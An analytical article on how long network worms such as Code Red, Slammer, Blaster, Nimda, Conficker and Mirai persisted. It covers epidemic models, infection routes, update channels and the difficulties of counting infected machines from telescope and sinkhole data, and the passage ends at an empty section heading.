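# Worms with several routes of infection and remote updates, and how long they lasted

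## How worms spread and how their lifespan is measured

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Worms first drew wide notice in 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Since then they have infected office computers, web servers, home routers and security cameras. Many worms spread in only one way, but some combine several, and some changed after release because their authors or strangers kept modifying them. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, spread by email, through web servers and across shared folders. Conficker, first detected in November 2008, gained new ways of spreading within weeks and could fetch new code from its authors. Mirai, Hajime and Mozi infect routers, cameras and similar household devices. How much the extra ways of spreading and the later changes lengthened these outbreaks depends on how an outbreak's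 length is defined, and on figures that are harder to collect than one might expect.

### Routes of infection and the vulnerable pool

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes worms from viruses by how much help they need from people to spread. A virus sits inside a file and spreads when someone opens or shares that file. A worm can spread by itself, so it usually spreads faster. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp, and many programs called worms arrive as email attachments and spread only if someone opens them.

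A route of infection, or vector, is a way of getting into a machine. It is often a software flaw, and code that uses that flaw to get in is called an exploit. A worm can also get in without an exploit, by guessing a weak password or by copying itself to a USB stick that someone later plugs into another computer.

How a worm chooses which addresses to try, called target selection, is separate from how it gets into a machine. Conficker tried random addresses across the whole internet, in its own local network and in ten neighbouring networks. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, fitted a model to data from the first day of the outbreak and concluded that none of these search patterns would have caused an epidemic alone, but the mixture did. This result concerns target selection, because on that first day all three patterns led to the same flaw in Windows, and a machine with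 the patch was safe from all of them.

The vulnerable pool is the set of machines that a given route can infect at a given time. It can be far smaller than the number of machines running the targeted software. Weaver and colleagues cite Code Red, a 2001 worm that infected about 360,000 of an estimated 10 million machines with Microsoft's web server software. Even so, the evidence suggested that it had reached essentially every vulnerable server open to the public internet. Patching shrinks the pool slowly because many organisations collect patches and test them together before installing any. New machines with old flaws enlarge it.

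A second route may therefore offer another way into the same machines, or it may reach machines that the first could not, such as office computers behind a firewall that blocks scanning but allows email. Weaver and colleagues observed that some of the most successful worms combined several methods, which let them get past any defence aimed at a single method, however effective.

### What counts as an update

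The word "update" covers several events with quite different effects. In the narrow sense, it means that a worm's authors push new code to machines the worm has already infected. This requires an update channel, and crude ones existed early on. The Sonic worm queried websites for new code, and Hybris also checked Usenet newsgroups and verified new modules cryptographically before running them. Code delivered this way can reach a large infected population quickly, so thousands of machines can start using a new exploit at once. Conficker's authors pushed code in March 2009, when they moved part of their botnet (a set of infected machines that an operator can command) to the Conficker C variant.

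A new release by the same authors starts at a disadvantage because it has to find its own machines to infect. One example is Conficker B, released on 29 December 2008, which added USB sticks and weakly protected shared folders as routes of infection.

Forks are new versions of a worm made by strangers who have obtained its source code. An early example was Slapper, whose author inserted a new exploit into the source code of an older worm, Scalper. Weaver and colleagues concluded that an attacker with a working framework could release a scanning worm almost as soon as a flaw became public. Mirai has been forked far more. *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cyber-response team, ThaiCERT, puts the number of variants in the hundreds, more than nine years after the original outbreak. Whether a fork counts as part of the old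 outbreak or as a new one is partly a matter of convention, but the choice can change a worm's apparent lifespan from months to a decade.

### Four meanings of lifespan

The growth period runs from release until the infected population stops rising. The tail is the period after that, when infected machines remain, often for years. Operator control lasts as long as someone can send the machines commands. A code family lasts as long as anyone builds and releases new versions from the same source code.

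Conficker's lifespan depends on whether one measures its operators' control, its growth or its remaining infections. The operators had effective control for some months, until an alliance of companies and researchers cut their connection to most of the botnet during the first half of 2009. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied almost six years of records on the infected machines. In most of the 62 countries they examined, infections peaked around the end of 2010, roughly two years after release. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years on.

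In a more recent case, an update sent in late 2023 aimed to dismantle the Mozi botnet, and many observers described the result as a complete takedown. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (2026) found that devices were still exchanging messages, scanning and spreading the malware more than two years later, although no one was maintaining the botnet.

Code families can outlive takedowns. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, covers several botnets, including Aisuru. After a police and industry operation in March 2026, only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers remained active. Within four months, its reported infrastructure had grown to more than twice its size before the operation. Counts of reported servers also rise when more people look for them, so the doubling may overstate the recovery, but the operation clearly did not end the family.

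### When an infection persists

The simplest account of persistence comes from the study of disease. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White adapted it to computer viruses in the early 1990s, and Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), give the equation. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable pool. Let β be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean, and γ the rate per day at which infected machines get cleaned. Then

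di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The first term is new infections, which slow down as clean machines become scarce. The second is cleanup. The two balance when β(1 − i) equals γ, which gives a steady infected share of

i = 1 − γ/β

as long as β is larger than γ. If β is smaller, cleanup wins at every level of infection and the worm dies out exponentially.

If each machine infected by a worm can cause up to 0.5 infections per day through one route and 0.3 through another, β is 0.8. With a cleanup rate of 0.2 per day, the infected share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. At that level, only a quarter of the worm's attempts reach a clean machine, so each infected machine causes 0.2 new infections per day, which matches the cleanup rate. The first route alone would sustain an infected share of 60%, so the second adds a fairly modest 15 percentage points while both routes are open.

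If defenders close the first route, the two-route worm drops to 1 − 0.2/0.3, about 33%, and stays there. The worm with only the first route can no longer spread, and cleanup halves the number of machines it infects every three and a half days. From 60,000 machines, it would fall to one in about eight weeks. In this model, an extra route helps a worm mostly after defenders have closed the other.

Even a second route too weak to sustain the worm prolongs its life. If that route produced only 0.15 infections per day, the worm would still die out after the first route closed. But once few machines remained infected, the population would shrink at about 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 per day, with a half-life of about 14 days instead of three and a half.

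The arithmetic relies on assumptions that don't hold in real outbreaks. It adds the two rates together, which is correct only if both routes reach the same pool of machines. It also assumes that every machine is equally likely to reach every other. Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that in a real network the threshold depends on the pattern of connections. The infection dies out if the ratio of the infection rate per link to the cleanup rate is below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are linked. Because λ is at least the average number of links per machine, and much larger where a few machines have very many, the simple formula can predict that an infection will die out when it actually persists. Equal mixing is a tolerable approximation for a worm that scans random addresses, apart from the effect of firewalls, but a poor one for a worm that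 spreads through address books.

Most importantly, the model assumes that every cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again. This is true of a camera with a fixed factory password, which loses the infection when it restarts and is soon reinfected. But a computer whose owner has installed the patch leaves the vulnerable pool permanently, and if enough computers are patched, the share of infected machines no longer stays constant.

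### How long the tail lasts

Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models on Conficker and gave them up. Those models assume constant rates of infection and cleanup, which may hold for a few weeks but hardly for six years, and in some countries quite different combinations of values fitted the data equally well. They settled for a plain description: growth that levels off at a peak, followed by decline at a constant percentage. If H is the number of infected machines at the peak, the number t weeks later is

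H × e^(−γt)

Here γ has a new meaning. It is the net decay rate, the rate at which the population shrinks after new infections have offset part of the cleanup. Solving for the time T at which the population has fallen to some lower level h gives

T = ln(H/h)/γ

At a net decay of 1% a week, close to the median of 0.9% that Asghari and colleagues measured for Conficker, a worm takes about 461 weeks, or nearly nine years, to fall from 100,000 machines to 1,000. A worm that peaked at 200,000 would take only about 69 weeks longer, because the decay is exponential and doubling the peak adds one half-life. Halving the net decay rate would double the first worm's time to about 921 weeks.

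An extra route of infection lengthens a worm's tail mainly if it slows the net decay. Suppose that owners clean 1.5% of infected machines a week and new infections replace 0.5%, for a net decay of 1%. If another route adds 0.25% a week, net decay falls to 0.75% and the tail grows from 461 weeks to about 614. Doubling the worm's peak would lengthen the tail by less, so a route that makes an outbreak larger need not make it last much longer.

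### Counting infected machines

No one can inspect every computer on the internet, so researchers count infected machines by the traffic they send. One instrument is the network telescope, a large block of addresses that no real machine uses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, and a good part of the traffic they receive comes from worms trying addresses at random. CAIDA's *network telescope* page describes one, run by internet researchers in San Diego, that covers about 1/256 of the older, four-part internet addresses and so receives about one in 256 probes from a randomly scanning worm. It usually detects a newly infected machine that sends ten probes a second within half a minute. But many worms do not choose addresses evenly, and a telescope misses infections that spread by email or USB stick unless the infected machine also scans, which is a serious gap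 when measuring worms with several routes of infection.

Many infected machines contact a web domain for instructions. Defenders who gain control of the domain can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, which logs the address of each machine that contacts it and the time of contact. This works regardless of how the worm reached the machine. However, sinkholes miss machines behind firewalls that block the outgoing connection, and a sinkhole outage can look like a sudden drop in infections. The Conficker record has gaps of hours and, in one case, several weeks. Peer-to-peer botnets, whose members pass instructions to each other, may have no domain to take over, so researchers use crawlers, programs that join the network and request the addresses of other members.

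Logs of this kind mostly record addresses, which don't reliably identify individual machines. Many internet providers periodically give their customers new addresses, so one infected computer can appear in the logs many times. Asghari and colleagues compared Germany, where addresses typically changed every 24 hours, with the Netherlands, where a customer might keep one for months. A weekly count of addresses would greatly overstate the number of infected computers in Germany.

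In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), Böck, Levin and colleagues measured how far counting IP addresses overstates the number of devices, using a set of volunteer-hosted devices whose true number they knew. The count of distinct addresses was 1.14 times the real number over a day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. These factors will not apply exactly to a botnet, because the devices run almost continuously and are mostly in Europe and North America. Earlier researchers found that a daily address count for the Torpig botnet was 36.5% too high. The 2023 measurements suggest that *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), an assessment of a Dutch scheme for sharing infection data, was optimistic in treating daily counts as nearly free of this error. Daily counts are still much more reliable than monthly ones.

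The number of addresses recorded over several months can far exceed the number of devices infected on a given day. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded 881,616 addresses for Hajime during eight months in 2022 and 2023, but its two estimates of the botnet's average daily size were about 14,300 and 17,900. Some of the difference must come from real turnover among infected devices, but reporting 880,000 bots would have overstated the botnet's daily size by a factor of about fifty.

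Shared addresses make counts of infected computers too low. The computers behind a home router typically share one public address, and some providers put large groups of customers behind a single address too. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their study for this reason. Böck and colleagues know of no way to count the infected computers behind a shared address unless each bot has its own identifier.

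Counting errors affect estimates of lifespan less than estimates of size. If a method miscounts by a constant factor, the factor cancels in the ratio H/h and the decay rate is still correct. This is why Asghari and colleagues could use hourly averages that captured only a fraction of the infected machines. An error that changes over time, however, can distort the decay rate. Conficker infections in China seemed to collapse near the end of 2010, and the researchers found hints that the cause was a move to a newer type of address that the sinkhole could not record.

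### A fast part and a slow part

A single decay rate is a simplification that does not hold for Mirai. In *The Mirai Botnet*, Ullrich (2017) used a year of sensor data from the Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service of the SANS Institute, to track scans of port 2323, one of the numbered channels that early versions of Mirai tried when looking for devices with remote login switched on. The sum of two declines fitted the data best. A third of the infected systems had a half-life of 150 days, and the rest had a half-life of 12 days. Ullrich reports the same pattern in outbreaks as far back as Nimda and Code Red. In the 2003 Slammer outbreak, owners patched the fast-declining group within hours and the slow-declining group "never".

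The slow third determines how long the tail lasts. If every device had belonged to the fast part, scanning would have fallen to 1% of its starting level in about 80 days. With a third of them in the slow part, that fall takes about 760 days. Ullrich's explanation is that many of the devices have no simple patch and a password that their owners cannot change, while the infection disturbs the owner's network too little to force a repair. This suggests that an extra route of infection may lengthen a tail by reaching machines that nobody looks after, as well as by causing reinfection. A worm that gained a few thousand of those machines would outlast one that gained many times as many regularly maintained office computers.

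The number of infected devices probably fell more slowly than the fitted half-lives imply. Later versions of Mirai used port 2323 less, so a device that lost an early version and caught a later one dropped out of the data while still infected. By September 2017, 5,000 to 10,000 addresses a day were scanning port 2323, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 scanning the standard port for the same kind of login, though other bots also scanned that port.

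## Code Red, Slammer and Blaster: how long single-route worms lasted

Worms with one route of infection and no update channel also persisted long after their initial outbreaks. Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Blaster (2003) each depended on a single flaw in Microsoft software that already had a patch when the worm appeared, and none had a built-in way to receive new code. If worms this simple lasted for years, a later worm's long survival is not in itself evidence that extra routes or updates kept it going.

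### Code Red

Code Red used a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft published the patch on 26 June 2001, and the worm appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly at first because a programming mistake made every infected machine try the same list of addresses. A version without the mistake followed on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had limited spreading to the first 19 days of each month. After that, infected machines were meant to attack the White House website.

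The worm existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it. It survived the pause because some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept spreading it. Paxson (2005) points out in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* that one such machine was enough to restart the outbreak on 1 August. By the end of that day, about 275,000 addresses were spreading the worm.

Moore and colleagues also checked a random 10,000 of the original addresses each day to see whether the machines there had the patch. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32% had it before the worm returned. The share then rose to 64%, but it varied widely between countries. On 14 August it was 66% in Britain and 13% in China. The number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, which is odd for web servers, since companies rarely switch them off at night. Moore and colleagues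 suspected that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

In August 2001 Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, largely displaced the original. Code Red II stopped on 1 October, as its author had programmed it to, and Code Red returned on its old monthly cycle. Paxson's slides from February 2005 still describe Code Red as endemic. In October 2010, more than nine years after the outbreak, a reader commenting on Liston's *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity* (2010) on the Internet Storm Center's website mentioned still seeing it "once in a while", though this is only an anecdote.

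Code Red II shows how long machines stayed vulnerable. According to Paxson, someone released it again with an end date of October 2003, and another release followed in January 2004, two and a half years after the patch. Paxson also attributes the cleanup of 80% of the remaining Code Red II infections to the start of the Blaster outbreak. Owners who had ignored Code Red II for months apparently dealt with it only when Blaster forced them to look at their machines.

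### Slammer

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and its desktop edition. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply from the target, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because errors in the worm's random number generator kept some infected machines from trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring. Many networks blocked port 1434, which Slammer used, within an hour. This relieved the congestion the worm had caused, but by then it had reached almost every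 machine it could infect.

Later sightings are scattered. In August 2004 Scott Genung told a university security mailing list about what looked like a new Slammer outbreak that had doubled his network's incoming traffic (quoted in a reply, Pearson 2004). In *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, Wustrow, Karir and colleagues compared a week of traffic at a large network telescope from each February between 2006 and 2010. They found a big spike on port 1434 in 2008 and confirmed from the packets' contents that it was Slammer. They found its return on that scale puzzling, five years after the outbreak. The spike need not have involved many machines, since in 2003 a single infected machine could send as many as 26,000 packets a second.

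Counts of infected addresses are more informative than traffic. In October 2010 Kevin Liston of the Internet Storm Center ran a campaign in which volunteers reported infected machines to the networks responsible for them. *SQL Slammer Clean-up* (Liston, 2010) reports 54 Slammer addresses on one set of sensors on the first day and 79 at the end of the month. Of the 47 addresses that appeared on more than ten days, about 13 seemed to have stopped transmitting. The campaign may have removed some of those, but it did not reduce the total.

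Slammer's activity dropped sharply the following March, and nobody established why. The Storm Center counted 106 to 158 sources a day up to 10 March and 16 to 52 a day afterwards (Shortt, 2011, *Port 1434*). The security company Kaspersky also saw a drop in data from its customers' computers. *The decline and fall of Slammer?*, published on its research site Securelist, reports 711 attacking machines on 8 March and 296 four days later. The number of computers they attacked each day fell from over 200,000 to about 15,000. Microsoft had just released its monthly patches, but none of them concerned SQL Server. Filtering by one large provider would not explain a drop across China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain.

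A few very active machines probably account for much of the fall. Between 8 and 12 March, the Storm Center's log entries for the port fell by a factor of 35, while the number of sources fell by a factor of less than five. A reader who monitored a German university's network commented that one source had sent two thirds of the Slammer traffic there around the time of the drop. So the volume of leftover traffic is a poor measure of how many machines are still infected.

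Slammer seems to have gone by early 2023. In *Slammer* (2023), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, John Kristoff describes monitoring about 300 widely distributed systems for several weeks without receiving any Slammer packets. Infected machines could still exist on private networks or behind port filters, many of which have been in place since 2003.

If both counts are taken at face value, Slammer's fall from 75,000 machines in January 2003 to Kaspersky's 711 in March 2011 is an average net decay of about 1.1% a week, compared with a median of 0.9% for Conficker. The Slammer figure is rough because the two counts come from different instruments. It also includes the rapid patching of the first hours, so the machines still infected after the first days must have disappeared more slowly than 1.1% a week. On this evidence, a worm with one route of infection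 and no updates had a long-term decline about as slow as Conficker's.

### Blaster

Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and used a flaw in RPC, a Windows component that accepts requests from other computers. Ordinary home and office computers ran RPC, so many more machines were vulnerable to Blaster than to Slammer. The patch was less than four weeks old. In the first hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes. A network telescope covering 1/256 of the internet recorded almost 15,000 infected addresses in the busiest hour and about 106,000 over 24 hours. The hourly number began to fall within eight hours, and for about four days it halved roughly every 12 hours. At that rate it would have dropped below one in about a week, but it levelled off.

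A year later the same telescope still recorded Blaster traffic from up to 500 addresses an hour and 4,100 a day. Over August and September 2004 it recorded more than 200,000 addresses. That total is inflated because machines changed addresses, but the traffic came from roughly 90,000 separate blocks of 256 addresses, so many machines must have been infected.

Most of the infected machines seen later were not those infected at the start. About 73% of the later addresses were in blocks of 256 addresses where the telescope had recorded no infection during the outbreak. Providers move customers between blocks, which explains part of this, but even with blocks of 65,536 addresses the figure was 37%. Blaster was evidently still infecting new machines as owners cleaned or retired the old ones. It also started again whenever an infected computer restarted.

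In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool that removed Blaster and installed the patch. Millions of people downloaded it, yet the telescope's counts barely changed that month. Presumably most of their machines were not among those still spreading the worm. Microsoft said the tool had helped clean 8 million computers, about 75 times the telescope's highest daily count. The reason for this gap is unclear, so the size of the outbreak remains very uncertain. Neither the telescope nor a large collection of firewall logs showed any Blaster traffic from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet.

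Two years after the outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Few of them came from computers with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a 2004 upgrade that turned on an improved firewall by default. In February 2008, port 135, which Blaster used, received 12.9% of the packets sent over TCP, the internet's main connection protocol, at the telescope that Wustrow and colleagues used. The share was 1.3% a year later, and by 2010 the port no longer appeared among the busiest. Other worms also used port 135, so these figures don't show when Blaster died out.

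### Why one route was enough

Restarting a machine removed Code Red or Slammer but left the flaw open, so the simple epidemic model can give a rough estimate of how few vulnerable machines each worm needed to keep going. At its fastest, the number of machines infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, that is about 7,000 new infections a day from each infected machine while nearly all the others are clean. The rate falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines, so if every machine restarted once a day, Slammer could have kept going with about 11 of them.

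Code Red spread much more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes in a pool of about 360,000 machines. To survive, it would have needed about 13,000 vulnerable machines if they restarted daily, or about 450 if they restarted once a month. The real thresholds for both worms were higher, because the calculation ignores filters, machines that are switched off at night and Code Red's monthly pauses. Still, Slammer's threshold is so low that its survival depended almost entirely on whether anyone left vulnerable machines online. A second route of infection might have added a good deal if it reached other machines or still worked after the port filters went up, but a second route into the same machines would have added practically nothing.

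Some single-route worms die out sooner. Code Red II had a built-in end date, and Witty, a 2004 worm that spread through security software, gradually corrupted the disks of the machines it infected. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster did little to make owners act after the first disruption had passed.

### How well the three match the later worms

Of the three worms, Blaster is the most similar to Conficker. Both infected ordinary Windows computers, and Conficker first spread through a similar flaw in the same component. Code Red and Slammer resemble Mirai in that a restart removes the infection but leaves the machine open to reinfection. But their victims could install a patch, which many owners of Mirai-infected devices cannot do, so none of the three is a good model for a worm that infects household devices.

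Because infections decline roughly exponentially, the number of computers a worm could infect matters less to this comparison than when it was released. In 2001 and 2003, many Windows computers were connected to the internet without a firewall. By Conficker's release in late 2008, Windows had shipped with one turned on for four years. A single-route worm released then might have faded faster than Blaster did. If so, comparing Conficker with these older worms understates how useful its extra routes and updates were.

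The measurements are also much weaker than Conficker's six years of sinkhole records. Only Blaster has counts from the same instrument a year apart. Slammer has the best long record, partly because its first packet contains the whole worm, which makes it easy to recognise. Code Red and Blaster can be identified only after the target answers, and most telescopes never answer. The 2004 study summarised in Pang's *Internet Background Radiation* therefore set up programs to reply to the scans. It found that worms and automated break-in tools sent most of the traffic reaching unused addresses, but this does not show how many machines each worm still occupied.

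Code Red and Blaster were also changed after their first release. The version of Code Red that infected 359,000 machines was a corrected one, and a Blaster variant appeared two days after the original. These new versions had to find their own victims, through the same flaw as before. The three worms therefore show how long an outbreak can last with one route of infection and no update channel, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when nobody changes a worm.

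## Nimda: several routes of infection at once

Nimda began to spread on the morning of 18 September 2001, two months after Code Red. It ran on nearly every version of Windows then in use, so it infected home and office computers as well as web servers. Although the Morris worm had also used several routes in 1988, many observers at first took Nimda for two programs, an email virus and a web server worm striking at the same time, according to eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* (2001). Patches for all the software flaws it used had been available for months.

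### The routes one by one

An infected computer collected email addresses from the user's mailbox and saved web pages, and sent each one a copy of the worm as an attachment. Outlook and Outlook Express used Internet Explorer to display messages, and a flaw in older versions of the browser started the attachment as soon as the recipient opened or previewed the message. CERT/CC (2001), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that the worm repeated the mailing every ten days. The browser patch did not fully close this route, because a patched computer still asked the user whether to open the attachment, and the default answer was to open it. Swart (2001) observed in *Nimble Nimda Numbed My Network!* that most users accept the default.

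Nimda also copied itself into every folder the user could write to, including folders that other machines shared over the local network. Someone on another machine then had to open or preview one of the copies, but could do so without knowing it. The worm placed some copies beside Word documents under the name of a component that Word loads, so opening one of those documents was enough to start it.

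Nimda could infect web servers without any action by a user. Infected computers scanned for machines running IIS, the Microsoft web server software that Code Red had attacked, and used different flaws from those Code Red had used to run commands that should have been off limits to outsiders. According to a preliminary report by SANS (2001), the worm picked half its targets from the block of 65,536 addresses around its own, a quarter from a larger surrounding block and a quarter at random from the whole internet.

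Nimda also tried the back doors that Code Red II and an earlier worm called sadmind/IIS had left on some servers. A back door is a hidden way for outsiders to run commands. Installing Microsoft's patches did not remove these back doors, and SANS cited a survey by the internet research company Netcraft that found many patched servers still had one.

Once on a web server, the worm added a short script to the site's pages. The script made a visitor's browser download the worm, and vulnerable versions of Internet Explorer then ran it without prompting the user. F-Secure, an antivirus company, describes Nimda as the first worm to alter existing websites to offer infected files to visitors.

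| Route | Machines reached | Did a person have to act? | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email attachment | Windows PCs | Yes, by opening or previewing the message; on patched PCs, also by accepting the attachment | Browser patch against the automatic start; mail filters and antivirus software against the rest |
| Network shares | PCs and file servers with shared folders | Yes, by opening or previewing a planted file, or a document beside one | Limits on who can write to shared folders; antivirus software |
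| Web server flaws | Machines running IIS | No | Server patches; a firewall that blocks web connections from outside to machines that are not public web servers |
| Back doors | IIS machines that an earlier worm had infected | No | Removal of the back door; the same firewall rule |
| Infected web pages | PCs of people who visited the site | Yes, by visiting; on patched PCs, also by accepting the download | Browser patch; switching off JavaScript |

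Contemporary accounts disagree about the number of routes mainly because they group them differently. In *Nimda Worm*, a summary for the Bugtraq security mailing list on the evening of the outbreak, Ahmad (2001) counted three and left out network shares. SANS and eWeek counted four because they treated the server flaws and the back doors as one route into web servers. The first version of the CERT advisory, which AusCERT, the Australian response team, republished as *ESB-2001.401* (2001), listed those two separately, for a total of five.

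Some of Nimda's five routes shared a step, so one defence could work against two of them. Email and infected web pages relied on the same browser flaw to start the worm automatically, and one patch stopped this for both. On both routes into web servers, the worm broke in and then made the server fetch the worm's main file from the attacking machine through TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. CERT/CC advised networks to block TFTP at the firewall. *Worms don't care if you're "not a bank"* (Yackley, 2003) describes a case from June 2002 in which this block worked. For about six hours, a web server at Yackley's firm obeyed commands of the kind Nimda sent, for reasons nobody could explain. One attacking machine sent it a command to fetch a file, and the attempt failed only because the firewall refused the TFTP connection.

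### How the routes worked together

Many company firewalls in 2001 stopped outsiders from connecting to internal web servers but let email through and relied on the mail server to remove anything harmful. Mail servers recognised viruses by their signatures, and no signature for Nimda existed in the first minutes or hours. Infected messages therefore reached employees' computers, which began to scan from inside the firewall. Half the addresses they scanned were neighbouring ones, so they soon tried the company's internal web servers. F-Secure notes that Code Red could not reach such servers directly.

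An infected internal server then passed the worm to colleagues who opened the company's web pages, even if they had never received the email. The worm also spread through shared folders to file servers and to computers that ran no web server. Each newly infected PC sent more emails and started more scans. PBS (2001) reported the next day that one company had found the worm on its private network but not on its public website.

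Swart, the only network security engineer at a research organisation with about 2,500 users, described an outbreak there that infected five servers. One was a web server that had all of Microsoft's available security patches. A user on the same network had installed a small web server on an unpatched workstation, from which she uploaded pages to the patched server. Another infected machine was a file server that a routine scan in August had found vulnerable to Code Red II. Its administrator had since patched it and reported no sign of that worm. Nimda could have been copied to the web server from the workstation, and could have entered the file server through a back door left by Code Red II, though neither explanation is certain. Neither server had antivirus software.

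The organisation's parent body scanned all incoming and outgoing email for viruses, but the network accepted web connections from outside without restriction, so Nimda could have attacked the web servers directly even if the mail filter had caught every copy. Patching every server might not have been enough either, because a patch repairs only one program. Nimda could still have infected office computers by email and then copied itself from them into the servers' shared folders.

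The clearest benefit of the extra routes was therefore reach. Counts from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory offer some support from outside company networks. Over several months from July 2001, researchers there confirmed attacks from 139,000 addresses infected with Code Red, 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda. About 20,000 addresses showed two of the worms and 1,000 showed all three, so at least 42,000 of the Nimda addresses, or two thirds, had shown neither of the other worms. Some of these may have been old victims whose addresses had changed, so the true share of new machines is probably lower.

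### How fast it spread

The same laboratory recorded the start of the outbreak with sensors that covered only about one in 32,768 internet addresses. Within half an hour, web connections from machines with confirmed Nimda infections rose from almost none to a sustained rate of nearly 100 a second. The total rate of probing, including machines the researchers could not confirm were infected, was about three times as high.

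A hundredfold rise in half an hour means doubling about every four and a half minutes. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about four hours for the same rise. The comparison is rough because Nimda's starting level is uncertain. The number of connections is also a poor guide to the number of machines, because Nimda sent each target a series of 16 requests, and some reports to SANS described up to 13 repetitions of the series.

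The researchers warned that they might have undercounted machines infected with Nimda, because they counted only those that launched web attacks and the worm also spread in other ways. Its preference for nearby addresses would also have lowered the count. An infected machine sent only a quarter of its probes to the internet at large, so a distant sensor was less likely to notice it than to notice one that scanned entirely at random at the same rate.

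Nimda's fast start does not show that having several routes made it spread faster. Email may have given it a head start by infecting many offices at once at the beginning of the American working day, but Nimda also tried neighbouring addresses more often than distant ones, which may have helped. Of two later worms that each had a single route, Blaster spread about half as fast as Nimda in its first hours, and Slammer spread far faster than Nimda.

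The surge was short. SANS reported that probes jumped at around 13:00 GMT and declined gradually over the following hours. Computerworld's *Nimda worms slows, some see continued spread* reports that average website response times, normally 223 milliseconds according to one monitoring service, rose as high as 700 on the Tuesday and had returned to about 200 by midday on Wednesday. One analyst concluded from such figures that Nimda was finished, while Roman Danyliw of CERT/CC said it was still spreading. The following months showed that Danyliw was right and that the worm was still infecting machines after website performance had recovered.

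### How many machines it infected

Estimates of the total number of infected machines range from under 100,000 to more than 8 million. The lowest comes from the Internet Storm Center, which collects reports from many networks. SANS reported that the center counted just over 86,000 addresses sending web probes on 18 September. That count missed infected machines that had not probed any of the contributing networks. It must also have included some machines infected with Code Red II or with Code Red, which was still in its monthly spreading period.

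CAIDA, which runs the San Diego telescope, counted more than 450,000 addresses in the 29 hours to 17:00 GMT on 19 September, according to Yackley. It also published graphs of the infected machines it observed in each 15-minute interval. Ogden (2001), in *Question about Dynamic Graphs of the Nimda worm*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, asked whether such short intervals would miss machines that did not probe the monitor in time. The intervals could have missed some, but the 29-hour total is much less exposed to this error. Changing addresses should also have inflated the total only modestly over so short a period. The total left out infected computers whose scans never got past a company firewall, and it counted several computers behind one shared address as one.

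Antivirus companies and market researchers produced the other estimates. By the end of the first week, Trend Micro put the number of infected machines at about 180,000, most of them in the United States, while Network Associates predicted that it could eventually reach 2 million. eWeek reported both figures without explaining how either company arrived at its number. On the first day, eWeek's *Nimda Takes Over The Net* (2001) had predicted millions of infections by the end of the day. A week later, ITWeb's *Nimda makes enterprise re-evaluate Microsoft servers* (2001) gave a figure of about 2.2 million. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the research firm Computer Economics estimated 8.3 million infected workstations in two weeks.

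CAIDA's count and the 8.3 million agree only if there were about 18 infected computers for every address the telescope recorded. A large office with a single public address could have had that many, but a home could not. The two figures also cover different periods, and some computers were infected after CAIDA's count ended. CAIDA's figure is the best founded, because the telescope recorded traffic from the infected machines themselves. It suggests an outbreak somewhat larger than Code Red's 359,000 addresses. The true number of infected computers was probably higher, since Nimda spread readily where the telescope could not observe it, but there is no good basis for choosing between one million and eight million.

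### New versions

Nimda could not collect new code from its author, so any change to it required a new release. It did open the infected machine's drives to the network and give the guest account administrator rights, which meant other intruders could enter later, but they would have had to find and enter the machines themselves.

The antivirus company McAfee documented the first variant, Nimda.B, on 5 October 2001, less than three weeks after the original. According to Swart, someone had compressed the program and renamed its files. Swart had recommended that mail servers block attachments with the original file name, but that filter would have missed a renamed copy. The patches for the browser and the web server would still have worked against it, because the underlying flaws were the same. Antivirus companies eventually listed variants up to Nimda.G.

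Most later measurements of Nimda do not separate these versions. If a variant replaced the original on some machines, the counts would show one continuous outbreak, so they could overstate how long the version of 18 September lasted.

### Decline and survival

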